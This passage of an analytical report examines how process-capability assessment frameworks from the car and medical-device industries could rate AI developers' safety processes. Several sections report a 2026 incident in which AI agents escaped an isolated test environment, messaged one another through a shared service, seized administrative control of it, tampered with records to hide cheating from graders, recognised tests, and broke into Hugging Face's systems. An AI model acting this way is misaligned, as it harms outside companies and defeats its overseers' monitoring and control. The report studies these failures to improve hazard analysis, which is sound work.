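An assessor needs more knowledge of the field to give a high rating than to give a low one. Most outsiders could recognise the partial evidence that is enough for a P (partially achieved). Before giving an F (fully achieved), the assessor has to confirm that nothing important is missing from a hazard analysis, which requires knowing what could have been in it.

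Suppose a railway assessor examines the hazard log of the medicine assistant from the earlier example. It has 40 entries, each with a likelihood, a severity and a safety requirement, so the assessor rates hazard analysis F. A second assessor, who knows language models, reads the same log and notices that no entry covers long conversations, in which a model may fail to use an age the parent gave at the start. That assessor gives an L (largely achieved) or even a P. Adding an expert to the team would help, but the rating would then depend partly on which expert the team chose.

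Even outcomes do not always transfer between fields, as the car industry found when it extended its model from software to electronics. Software engineers often assemble a product step by step and test the connections along the way, while electronics engineers often assemble the whole board first. Electronics engineers cannot test a component without feeding it a signal and connecting a load, so testing the component already tests its connections. VDA says it therefore avoided the term "integration" in the process for verifying hardware against its design. An assessor who applied the software outcomes unchanged might mark down an electronics maker for lacking a stage that its work does not need.

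### Machine learning in the car industry

Machine learning required a larger adaptation. In version 4.0 of the automotive model, from 2023, VDA QMC added four engineering processes for it:

| Process | What the developer must achieve |
|---|---|
| MLE.1, Requirements analysis | Specify requirements for the model and its data; structure and prioritise them; check that they are correct and verifiable; analyse their effect on the operating environment; trace them to the software requirements and architecture; agree on them and communicate them |
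| MLE.2, Architecture | Develop an architecture; set starting values and ranges for the hyperparameters; evaluate the parts; define their interfaces; set objectives for resource consumption; trace the parts to the requirements; agree on the architecture and communicate it |
| MLE.3, Training | Specify an approach to training and validation; create the data set; optimise the model to meet its requirements; keep the data set consistent with the data requirements; agree on the trained model and communicate the results |
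| MLE.4, Model testing | Define a test approach; create a test data set; test the trained model; derive the deployed model and test it; trace the tests to the requirements and the results to the tests; communicate the results |

Hyperparameters are settings that control training, such as the learning rate. A fifth process, SUP.11, covers data management. The developer sets up a system for managing data, defines quality criteria, processes the data to fit the requirements and checks it against the criteria. The criteria might cover label consistency, and staff should also try to avoid sampling bias.

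Suppose a supplier is building a camera system that detects pedestrians. Under MLE.1, staff turn the software requirements into requirements for the model and its data, including how often the images should show rain, fog or a gravel road. They design the network under MLE.2 and train it under MLE.3. For MLE.4, they combine the conditions into test scenarios and decide how often each should occur in the test data. Three kinds of weather and two road surfaces, for example, give six scenarios. They test the trained model, then derive the version that will run on the car's hardware and test that too, because the two may behave differently.

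The machine-learning requirements process carries over well from other kinds of engineering. Its six outcomes nearly match the seven that VDA QMC lists for hardware requirements. The main differences are that the machine-learning version includes data requirements, specifies verifiable requirements where the hardware version specifies technically feasible ones, and combines two outcomes on tracing into one. Training has no such counterpart, because engineers do not normally produce a circuit board or a conventional program by optimising it against a data set.

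### One rating rule for each engineering process

In its 2026 guidelines, VDA gives assessors one rating rule for each of the four engineering processes:

| Process | What the assessor finds | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| MLE.1 | The data requirements omit the characteristics of the data, or matters such as labelling quality | The practice of specifying requirements gets no more than P |
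| MLE.2 | The architecture omits elements necessary to train, deploy or test the model | The practice of developing the architecture gets no more than P |
| MLE.3 | The chosen validation technique does not need separate training and validation data at the start | The assessor must not lower the rating of the training approach for this reason |
| MLE.4 | Staff used the test data to make major changes to the model or optimise it | The practice of specifying a test approach gets no more than P |

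The rule for model testing shows why general experience is not enough. When a conventional program fails a test, programmers fix the fault and run the same test again. In machine learning, each round of optimisation against the test data leaks information about that data into the model. The model soon fits the test data too closely, and its test results no longer show how well it would handle new examples.

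The same problem could arise in safety testing. Suppose an AI developer tests a chat model on 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses 940. Engineers train it on the 60 failures, repeat the test and record 1,000 refusals. An assessor with a background in conventional software would see that staff had found defects, corrected them and tested again, and might well give an F. A second assessor who also did not know VDA's rule could agree. Under that rule, the test approach would get no more than a P, and the developer would need fresh requests to show that the model had really improved.

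The difference could affect the capability level. Model testing has seven base practices, and the rule limits one of them. If an assessor gave the other six an F, the midpoints of the rating bands would average about 84%, which is an L. The process would reach level 1 but could not go higher. With an F for all seven, it could go on to level 2. (As before, such an average is only a rough guide.)

The rule for training keeps developers from being rated unfairly low. In k-fold cross-validation, staff divide the data into several parts and train the model repeatedly, each time holding back a different part to check the result. An assessor who expected a fixed validation set from the start might mistake its absence for a weakness. VDA similarly warns against treating repeated changes to the architecture as failure. Such changes are a normal part of the work, because even experienced staff cannot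 be sure that the first training run will reach the required quality.

Four rules do not cover much, given that assessors have nine for hardware requirements analysis alone. For machine-learning requirements they should also consider VDA's recommendations on software requirements, so some of the older guidance is still relevant. But VDA tells assessment teams to understand an organisation's context before deciding whether a rule applies. Teams therefore still need expertise, though less than they would without the rules.

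### Indicators that are still changing

The April 2026 preview of version 4.1 shows that the machine-learning indicators are still changing. In 2023, VDA QMC said that a model's test approach should include the expected result for each item of test data, but it left out pass/fail criteria, which it required for testing conventional software units. It has now added them. These criteria matter because a model can be useful without being right every time. If the camera system detects the pedestrian in 985 of 1,000 test images, the expected results show that it missed 15, but testers need pass/fail criteria to decide whether 15 is too many.

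VDA QMC also dropped the outcome on resource consumption, which reduced the architecture process from seven outcomes to six. Resource consumption is now only an example of what staff might analyse. VDA's guidelines for version 4.1, which date from a month earlier, still describe objectives for resource consumption as required. One assessor could therefore mark a developer down for lacking these objectives while another ignored their absence, each citing a current document.

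Even the vocabulary can mislead a newcomer. In the rest of the automotive assessment model, "validation" means showing that the finished product meets expectations in real use. In model training, it means a step in optimising the model, and VDA QMC points out the difference in a note. The 2023 note equated this step with optimising the hyperparameters. In the new version, staff may respond to a poor result by changing the hyperparameters or the data.

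### AI in medical devices

Regan and colleagues at Ireland's Dundalk Institute of Technology adapted a different framework, MDevSPICE. It is their centre's assessment model for medical device software, and it combines general software processes with the rules for medical devices. To extend it to AI, they searched a catalogue of British standards throughout 2024 and kept 19 as possibly relevant. They also considered guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU's AI Act and data protection law. From these documents, they extracted requirements that might affect the existing processes.

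The result, AI-MDevSPICE, has eight amended processes and three new ones. Five remain as they were: detailed design, integration and its testing, release, problem resolution, and change requests. The new processes come from ISO/IEC 5338, a 2023 standard on the life cycle of AI systems:

| New process | Purpose | Examples of what the manufacturer does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | Provide the knowledge needed to create the model | Interview experts, collect research papers and databases, and trace each piece of knowledge to its source |
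| Data engineering | Make sure that the data are suitable for creating and verifying the model | Decide which data to include, check labels, list possible biases, and match the data to the target population |
| Continuous validation | Check that the model still performs satisfactorily over time | Monitor data from the field, set thresholds that trigger action, and search for new hazards and misuse |

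Continuous validation addresses a problem that conventional software has to a lesser degree. A program that reads heart scans may become less accurate when hospitals buy new scanners, even if nobody has changed it. The manufacturer therefore needs a plan that states what data it will monitor, who will collect them and how often. If the model behaves unexpectedly, the manufacturer may need to update it or switch to a safer alternative.

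Most of Regan and colleagues' amendments add notes and considerations. For example, the development plan should now include or refer to a plan for the algorithm, which should take into account 14 groups of factors, from legal compliance to documentation. Staff who identify the items to keep under configuration management should consider the model's weights and training data as well as its code. Staff who classify the software by safety should consider how independently the device acts. One amendment to the maintenance process is firmer, adding a new base practice under which the manufacturer must verify a modified model before use.

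Notes keep the existing practices and outcomes, which fits the view that different fields can share them. But assessors must still decide how much an omission counts. For example, the basic practice in requirements analysis is to define and document all software requirements, and one of the nine added considerations is how to deal with unexpected behaviour, perhaps through fixed rules that keep the device safe. If a manufacturer has documented its requirements thoroughly but has none for unexpected behaviour, one assessor could treat this as a minor gap and another as a serious one.

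Regan and colleagues show which topics a careful reading of the standards would add to an assessment. They report no trial of AI-MDevSPICE and no comparison of assessors' ratings, so their paper provides no evidence that assessors can apply the additions consistently.

The researchers had to rewrite all the system-level processes for a reason unrelated to AI. Parts of MDevSPICE relied on a general software model that ISO/IEC had replaced, and the new model combines processes that used to be separate. Adapting a general framework can save effort at first, but it also means keeping up with that framework's revisions.

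### What carried over and what was new

Neither adaptation needed a new way of rating. VDA QMC applies the same N/P/L/F scale and the same management attributes to model training as to project management. Regan and colleagues confined their AI amendments to the processes. The processes themselves changed to very different degrees:

| Kind of work | Car industry | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Problem resolution and change requests | No separate version for machine learning | Unchanged |
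| Requirements analysis | New process, similar to the hardware one | Existing process with nine added considerations |
| Data | New process | New process |
| Building the model | New processes for architecture and training | New process for acquiring knowledge; notes on implementing software |
| Testing the model | New process | Notes and considerations in existing processes |
| Performance after release | Monitoring of data sources, within the data process | New process |

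VDA QMC calls its management and supporting processes "domain-independent", although by "domain" it means an engineering discipline such as hardware or software. Data management is an exception, because VDA QMC classes it as a supporting process but VDA's recommended scope includes it only when an assessment covers machine learning. Both adaptations needed a separate process for data, which suggests that the general models did not cover data adequately.

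The automotive model and AI-MDevSPICE differ on which process covers building and testing an AI model. In the automotive model, poor training lowers the rating of a process called training. In AI-MDevSPICE, it affects the rating for implementing and verifying software units, where good conventional programming could partly hide it. Ratings from the two assessment models would therefore be hard to compare, even if the same assessor gave them.

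On this evidence, ISO/IEC was right that fields can share a core of outcomes, but its claim that assessors need little help from experts looks too optimistic. The evidence is indirect for the safety extension, because neither adaptation revises the extension's three processes. The closest revision is to the risk management process in AI-MDevSPICE, where assessors should now consider causes of harm such as unrepresentative data, errors in preparing data and weaknesses in machine-learning software libraries. Hazard analysis at an AI developer would need similar additions, along with rating rules as specific as VDA's rule on test data.

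Such additions would make an AI developer's ratings harder to compare with those of a railway company. That would matter little to a regulator or customer comparing AI developers with each other, as long as all assessors use the same additions.

Both adaptations also assume that the developer knows what the system is for. In the automotive adaptation, the requirements for a machine-learning model come from the software requirements and may include the operating conditions the system is designed for. A company that develops only the machine-learning model starts from the requirements of its customers and other stakeholders. AI-MDevSPICE requires the manufacturer to justify its choice of quality measures by the device's intended use. Staff can use a stated function to decide which data are representative and which errors matter, but a general-purpose model has no single function on which to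 base those decisions.

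## What can be rated when failure modes are not known in advance?

The safety extension's engineering process works best when staff can begin by listing a system's important failure modes, which are the particular ways it can go wrong. A developer that cannot say exactly what a model is for will struggle to do this.

### A chain that begins with a list

In ISO/IEC's safety engineering process, staff estimate likelihood and severity, set safety integrity requirements and validate the product only for hazards they have identified. If the developer of the medicine assistant never considered that two medicines can be dangerous together, the assistant could pass validation with complete paperwork but without being tested on combinations of medicines.

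User feedback or experience with earlier products can bring a missed hazard into the chain, but only after someone has encountered the failure and recognised it as one.

### Why general-purpose models strain each step

Operating conditions are hard to list even inside the developer's own laboratory. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run in May 2026 in which an agent, a model that acts through software tools, had to complete a spreadsheet. The task depended on online files that the agent could not reach, though OpenAI had not meant to make it impossible. The agent kept looking for a workaround, and tried and failed to break through an internal service that supplied software packages. A list of operating conditions might well have included "no internet access", but it would also have needed to specify that the task required access.

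Estimates of likelihood and severity depend on knowing what the model can do, and developers learn much of that after training. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, began during tests that OpenAI ran to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Staff could hardly have estimated the probability of a hazard reliably when it depended on the ability they were still measuring. The probability can also change during training. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model involved and found that the model had probed its surroundings beyond the permitted limits more and more often.

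A safety integrity requirement applies under stated conditions, which is a problem when customers choose the conditions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the infrastructure around a test. The rate could be more than a hundred times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. A developer could set a sensible target for the model in ChatGPT, but the figure would be of little use for predicting how the same model behaves in a customer's own software.

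Validation can also mislead if a model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves safely whenever it thinks it is being tested, but fails in 5% of the conversations it takes to be real. If it recognises 80% of test conversations, the test will show a failure rate of 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. If it mistakes 10% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use will be 0.9 × 5%, or 4.5%. A developer that required a rate below 2% would approve the model based on the test result.

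OpenAI's agents sometimes recognised tests. One searched Hugging Face in May because it reasoned that the exercise might have come from there. Models also tried to hide their cheating from automated graders by tampering with records of their work. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, and the tampering it observed did not alter the logs available to its graders and monitors. This evidence does not show that the models behaved more safely when they noticed a test. In this case they behaved worse under test conditions than they would have in production, so a test can make a model look either more or less safe than it would be in production.

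### Level 4 with a handful of models

Level 4 requires enough instances of a process to show that it performs predictably. If one model release counts as one instance of hazard analysis, even a large developer has few.

Imagine a developer that has released four models without missing a serious hazard, as far as anyone knows. If the chance of a miss is p for each release, the chance of four clean releases is (1 − p)⁴. That equals 5% when p is about 0.53, so four clean releases cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a process that misses a serious hazard half the time:

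| Releases, all without a missed hazard | Highest miss rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

At four releases a year, 59 releases would take almost 15 years. The calculation also assumes that the chance of a miss stays the same, but developers keep changing their methods. After the July incident, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems, extended its monitoring of training and tests, and began rewriting its escalation rules. Every such change restarts the count, so a developer could reach level 4 in hazard analysis only by leaving the process unchanged for years, which would be a poor way to run it while the models keep changing.

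One option is to rate smaller instances, such as the handling of individual alerts. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour. It expects the teams it notifies to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company with hundreds of alerts a year could find the normal range of its response times and investigate the exceptions, so its alert handling could conceivably reach level 4. That rating would not cover dangerous behaviour that triggers no alert.

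Counting individual test runs would give much larger numbers but would overstate the evidence, because a thousand runs that share a discovery are closer to one instance than to a thousand. In the July incident, agents in separate runs passed on techniques and stolen credentials by leaving messages for one another in a shared internal service.

The choice of measure also matters, because a process can look stable by its overall failure rate while serious failures increase. In one training run, OpenAI found in retrospect that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant while the more serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply.

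### Rating the search instead

An assessor who cannot tell whether a hazard list is complete can still examine how the developer looks for hazards missing from it, including where staff searched, what they did with surprises and how quickly those surprises changed the safeguards. The 2025 version of the safety extension leaves some room for this, since ISO/IEC says that its indicators are not all-inclusive and that assessors can add others. Three existing approaches suggest what to add.

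The car industry has the most developed approach to failure modes that are not known in advance. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers driving functions that can be dangerous even when nothing is broken. For example, an emergency braking system may mistake a road sign for a vehicle and brake. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. It has a separate clause under which the developer evaluates the remaining risk from scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous.

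A test fleet can put a limit on the risk from scenarios that nobody has described. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through ISO's braking example, in which unintended braking must be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver. The developer calculates that benchmark by dividing the total distance driven in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 500 billion kilometres and 250,000 collisions, the benchmark is one collision per 2 million kilometres.

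If events occur independently and at a constant rate, the number of events over a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. At a true rate of one event per 2 million kilometres, the chance of driving d kilometres without an event would be e^(−d/2 million), which falls to 5% at about 6 million kilometres. A fleet that drives this far without braking needlessly has met the benchmark at 95% confidence, even if the engineers never learn which road signs or shadows might have triggered false braking.

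This method works for unintended braking because engineers already know that it is dangerous and only its triggers are unknown. With a general-purpose model, the dangerous behaviour may be new, and testers may see it without counting it as a failure. General-purpose models also have no obvious equivalent of the yearly collision figures, and the independence assumption fails once agents learn from each other's runs.

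The approach has limits even for cars. Betschinske and colleagues note that the required test distances become infeasible for highly automated vehicles, and they found no alternative that could fully replace driving on real roads. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review on the standard's topic, "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), points out that ISO suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but none for determining how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic* (2024) stresses that the risk depends on how likely and how harmful the scenarios are as well as on their number. ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, which are central concerns for AI developers.

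Monitoring after release transfers more easily to AI. Under ISO 21448, a manufacturer monitors vehicles in the field, which can include checking whether its estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. An assessor could likewise ask an AI developer for a comparison of what staff predicted at release with what users then experienced.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends this work to AI components in vehicles. ISO acknowledges that AI has too many applications and changes too fast for it to set detailed process or product requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. So it focuses on helping each project build its own assurance argument, a reasoned case that the AI component is safe enough. The document covers re-evaluating that argument periodically, collecting data in the field, and renewing approval after retraining.

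Given this concession, exact rating rules are likely to be hard to write for AI developers, whose products have a wider range of uses than a car does. The document also leaves hazard analysis to other standards, so it does not provide the missing list of failure modes. It covers only AI in vehicles, although ISO allows fields that lack their own guidance to use it as a reference.

### Starting from control instead of faults

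System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with the losses that a developer wants to prevent and the people or programs that are supposed to prevent them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to AI. Analysts draw the system as layers of controllers, each acting on the layer below and receiving feedback from it. They define a hazard as a state of the whole system that could, in bad conditions, lead to a loss, and then restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. One of the paper's constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy.

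The analysts then ask how each control action could be unsafe, usually in four ways, and trace what might cause it. For the action "stop a test run", the result could look like this:

| How the action can be unsafe | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is necessary | Responders let a run continue while its agents attack a shared service |
| Taking it causes harm | Responders erase the machines and lose the evidence of what agents left elsewhere |
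| It comes at the wrong time | Responders stop the run after agents have copied passwords |
| It ends too soon | Staff restart the tests before they know how the agents got out |

Rating the four rows does not require knowing which software flaw the agents will find. An assessor could check whether the developer's diagram of its controls covers training and internal tests as well as released products, and whether staff updated the diagram after a change.

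*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) argues that a more systematic hazard analysis than developers currently use would give greater assurance of safety. It also discusses the method's costs and limitations, and recommends further work to inform a decision on adopting it. STPA's results depend on how analysts draw the system. If they draw a software service only as a supplier of packages, they will not ask what happens when agents use it to exchange messages. Analysts still have to list what could go wrong, although the list is more general and therefore easier to complete. STPA also does not estimate how often a failure will occur.

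### What a failure discovery process could contain

These ideas could form a separate process on the assessor's list. The illustrative version below does not come from any standard. Its purpose would be to find failure modes the developer has not yet listed and act on them before they cause serious harm.

| Outcome | Evidence an assessor could request |
|---|---|
| 1. Staff plan the search across training, testing, internal use and release | A search plan that names the areas staff have left out and gives reasons |
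| 2. Staff contain the search | Limits on what a model can reach while staff probe it, with tests of those limits |
| 3. Staff look for surprises without a fixed list | Samples of model behaviour that reviewers read for anything unexpected |
| 4. Staff record and classify surprises | One log, including harmless cases and failed attempts, with stable rules for deciding what counts as a new type |
| 5. New types reach someone who can stop the work | Times of discovery, warning and decision |
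| 6. Staff look for other cases of each new type | Searches of older records and related models |
| 7. The findings change the safeguards | Revised hazard logs, tests and safety demonstrations |
| 8. Staff estimate what they have not found | An estimate with its assumptions, revised when the model or its use changes |

The second outcome is necessary because looking for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, as the July incident demonstrated.

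An assessor should test the search for unknown failures by planting some, rather than by counting the failures it finds. A long list may come from a thorough search or a careless developer, and a short one from a safe model or reviewers who missed its failures. A colleague outside the search team could alter 50 transcripts to include several kinds of unusual misbehaviour and see how many the reviewers notice. If they find 30, the search has an obvious weakness, although the 60% would not apply to real failures that are harder to spot than the planted ones. The developer could also record who discovered each serious failure first. Even if the plan looks impressive, the search is poor if customers and victims regularly discover failures before the developer's own staff do.

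Nobody can confirm that a search for unknown failures has missed nothing, so F (fully achieved) would have to mean that a competent expert today would find no significant weakness in the search. Assessors might agree less often on whether a search meets that standard than on whether the log exists.

### Estimating the failures still to come

Outcome 8 asks for an estimate, and statistics offers one that needs only a log. Suppose staff have recorded 500 failures and sorted them into types, and 20 of those failures are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing method, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a type nobody has recorded:

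chance of a new type ≈ types recorded exactly once / all recorded failures = 20/500 = 4%

To see why, suppose any one of the 500 failures in the log had arrived last. It would have been a new type only if no other failure in the log were of the same type, which is true of 20 of the 500. If the next failure comes from the same source, it should be a new type about as often.

The 4% is the share of failures, not of conversations, that are of a new type. If the model fails once in 10,000 conversations, a new type of failure will appear about once in 250,000. A service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 40 such failures daily. The estimate also does not cover severity, since the next new type could be a rude joke or an attack on another company.

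The log is easy to distort. If an automated test repeats an old failure 500 times and staff record each repetition, the estimate drops to 20/1,000, or 2%, although nobody has learned anything new. If staff instead split broad types into narrow ones, so that 60 failures are each the only one of their type, the estimate rises to 60/500, or 12%. This is why outcome 4 calls for stable classification rules, and why two developers' figures would be hard to compare.

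The method mainly assumes that future failures come from the same source as past ones, and a new model breaks this assumption. Retraining may remove common types of failure and create others that cannot yet be in the log. A change in how the model is used also breaks the assumption. Suppose the developer lets its chat model operate customers' computers, and this new use produces 30% of the next failures. If half of those are of new types, and the remaining 70% of all failures follow the old pattern, the chance that a failure is of a new type becomes 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 18%. The developer could find the 50% figure only by observing the new use. The old 4% estimate is least reliable just after a release, when a manager most needs it.

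The method is more useful for deciding whether to continue a search. If the estimate for an unchanged model is still 4% after another 500 genuine failures, staff are finding new types of failure at the same rate as before and have little reason to stop looking.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The illustrative process can be applied to a real incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models without some of their normal safeguards, in an environment meant to have no open internet connection. According to OpenAI, an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. Its agents got out of the environment, looked for solutions to their test tasks and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

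There had been earlier signs:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another in the package service |
| About 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through that service; an internal team notices message-board activity and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to a test whose agents are using the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
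| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrative control of the service; they rebuild it and block the known routes |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its agents were probably responsible |

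Set against the illustrative outcomes, most of the weaknesses lie in work that OpenAI did incompletely:

| Outcome | OpenAI's work before 19 July | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan the search | Monitoring of models' written reasoning focused on internal coding more than on research runs | Present but insufficient |
| 2. Contain the search | Isolated environments, but with shared services that agents could exploit | Present but insufficient |
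| 3. Look for surprises | The broad reviews of training records that OpenAI describes came after the incident | Apparently missing for these runs |
| 4. Record and classify | Staff noticed the messages in May and June but did not connect them into one recognised problem | Present but insufficient |
| 5. Escalate | Response leaders did not know of the message board's existence or understand its importance in early July | Present but insufficient |
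| 6. Look for other cases | Responders investigated the damaged service; the wider search of past runs came later | Present but insufficient |
| 7. Change the safeguards | OpenAI closed the routes it had found, and agents found another within days | Present but insufficient |
| 8. Estimate what remains | OpenAI's report contains no such estimate | Apparently missing |

An assessor with access to internal records might revise several of these judgements. The rows on escalation and safeguards are the best supported because they rest on OpenAI's own dated account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

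It is debatable how much of the failure mode was unknown. OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its trainers did not intend, a long-standing problem. A security engineer could also have listed "a model gains access to another company's systems" without special foresight. The less familiar part was that agents working on separate tasks would find each other and cooperate. An analysis of system states, as in STPA, could therefore have covered the hazard but missed this route to it. Listing the general hazard would have justified strong containment, but responders in June would not have learned from it why a message board mattered.

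One of the causes could also have been found by ordinary means. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the creators of the test data had said that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. An assessor would want to know when OpenAI's staff first learned that some tasks might have no solution, and whether anyone had considered what a persistent agent would do with one.

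### Judging the warnings without knowing the ending

The May observation, the June alert and the discovery of 5 July were all available at the time, but some evidence was not usable before July. OpenAI learned that cheating had increased during training only by reviewing old records with newer methods, which it had improved by studying this incident. Because the records already existed, that finding counts against OpenAI's search for surprises, but nobody on call in June could have consulted the finding.

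The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, because OpenAI developed that monitoring knowing about the incident. A better test of failure discovery would use a kind of misbehaviour that the designers had not seen.

Hindsight also makes a warning stand out from the others around it. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its report does not give the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. If responders saw 200 such alerts a year and one was dangerous, stopping the run every time would mean 199 unnecessary stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how disruptive a stop is. OpenAI now has teams pause an activity unless they can quickly establish that the alert is false, which means it accepts many unnecessary stops to avoid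 one break-in.

Assessors could reduce this bias when they rate escalation. One person would prepare the evidence that responders had on 27 June, remove the company's name and mix the case with alerts from other days that proved harmless. Other assessors would then decide which runs they would have stopped. If they stopped the June run, a low rating for the original decision would be fair. If they let it continue, the problem would be more with what the responders could see, and the assessors should lower the rating for the search instead.

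## Does a higher rating mean a safer developer?

A rating helps to judge an AI developer's safety only if it has predictive validity, meaning that it predicts a later result that matters, such as whether the developer's models cause harm. Assessors could agree perfectly on a rating that doesn't predict any such result.

Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues, in *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods*, distinguish this from content validity, which depends largely on experts' judgement that an assessment covers the right things. The safety extension's main support is content validity, since specialists wrote it and standards bodies approved it.

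Expert approval can mislead. El Emam and Goldenson (1999), in *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments*, describe a model that Nolan published in 1973 after watching the computing budgets of three firms rise. He concluded that every computing department passes through four stages. The model entered textbooks and came to be seen as well grounded, but a review of later tests found the support unconvincing. The supposed signs of maturity did not reliably rise together. El Emam and Goldenson asked whether process assessment was repeating this pattern. They judged the evidence by 1999 to be quite extensive and favourable, but it concerned the improvement of software projects.

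### Capability and project performance

The most direct tests of the ISO/IEC scale used projects from the second phase of the SPICE trials. El Emam and Birk studied 56 projects in 29 organisations for *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability* (1999). Their companion study, *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability* (1999), covered design, coding, and integration and testing, with 32 to 45 projects for each process. Journal versions of both followed in 2000.

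For each project, El Emam and Birk added up the five attribute ratings of levels 1 to 3, counting F (fully achieved) as 4 and N (not achieved) as 1, so the total could range from 5 to 20. They left out levels 4 and 5 because assessors often hadn't rated them. The assessment's sponsor, or a manager or senior engineer in the sponsor's place, judged the project's performance as excellent, good, fair or poor on six measures. El Emam and Birk ignored correlations weaker than 0.3 and tested the rest for statistical significance.

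The table gives the correlations for organisations with more than 50 IT staff. A positive number means that higher capability went with better performance, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result. (The first study coded good performance as a low number, so its signs are reversed here.)

| Performance measure | Requirements analysis (34 projects) | Design (27) | Coding (14) | Integration and testing (18) |
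|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the budget | −0.01 | 0.48* | 0.88* | 0.20 |
| Meeting the schedule | −0.22 | 0.68* | 0.45 | −0.16 |
| Customer satisfaction | 0.06 | 0.47* | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Satisfying specified requirements | −0.26 | 0.52* | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Staff productivity | 0.63* | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.50* |
| Staff morale | 0.31 | 0.55* | 0.52 | −0.20 |

Design capability correlated with five of the six measures. For meeting the schedule, the fitted line rises by about 0.155 of a grade for each point of capability, so a project with F on all five attributes would do about three-quarters of a grade better than one with L (largely achieved) on all five. Requirements analysis correlated only with productivity, and El Emam and Birk attributed this to less rework later in the project. In smaller organisations, only one of the 24 correlations was both large enough and statistically significant,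 the correlation of 0.45 between design capability and meeting the schedule. Either the scale works poorly for small organisations or these processes matter less to their results.

Of the six measures, satisfying specified requirements is probably the closest to safety, because a developer can include safety requirements in the specification. Its correlations with process ratings vary widely. Higher ratings for design were associated with meeting requirements better, but higher ratings for requirements analysis were associated with meeting them slightly less well, both in large organisations and in small ones (−0.30). Neither negative correlation passed El Emam and Birk's threshold, so both may be due to chance. They don't support the idea that a better-rated requirements process leads to a product that meets its requirements.

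The positive results also call for caution. Sponsors filled in the questionnaire at about the time of the assessment, so the studies show that good ratings and good performance occurred together, not that ratings predict later performance. A sponsor who knew that a project had earned high ratings may have judged its performance more favourably. Some organisations contributed several projects, up to eight in the requirements study, and these were hardly independent of one another. El Emam and Birk themselves warned that researchers with an interest in process assessment may leave disappointing results unpublished.

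They studied processes one at a time because an overall score can hide where a correlation comes from. In their example, an overall score adds up the capability of five processes, which correlate with each other at 0.3 on average. One process correlates with performance at 0.95 and the other four at only 0.25 each. The overall score correlates with performance at about 0.6, which would be good enough for a customer choosing a supplier, but a developer deciding what to improve could easily spend its money on the four processes that hardly matter.

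### From budgets to accidents

Older research on the Capability Maturity Model has broadly similar findings. Goldenson and colleagues surveyed 138 people from 56 organisations and report that 80% of respondents at level 3 called their ability to meet schedules good or excellent, against 39% at level 1. Some studies used firmer data than survey answers. El Emam and Birk describe work by Krishnan and Kellner, who found fewer defects in delivered software where capability was higher, and by Harter and colleagues, who found the same for defects in testing across 30 products from one company. McGarry and colleagues found no strong relationship across 15 projects in a single organisation.

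Defects are more closely related to safety than budgets are, but none of the earlier studies that El Emam and Birk review used accidents as the outcome. A defect is usually a departure from what the developer intended, and some defects, such as misspelt menu items, injure no one. An accident can also happen when a product does exactly what its developer specified. The medicine assistant whose developer overlooked combinations of medicines, for example, could harm someone without having any such defect.

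Better project performance could even increase the total harm. Suppose an AI developer improves its processes until each release causes half as much harm, and the same improvements let it release three times as many models. The public would then suffer 50% more harm in total. An assessor who used productivity as evidence of a good process would count the faster releases in the developer's favour.

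### Can a good process show that a product is safe?

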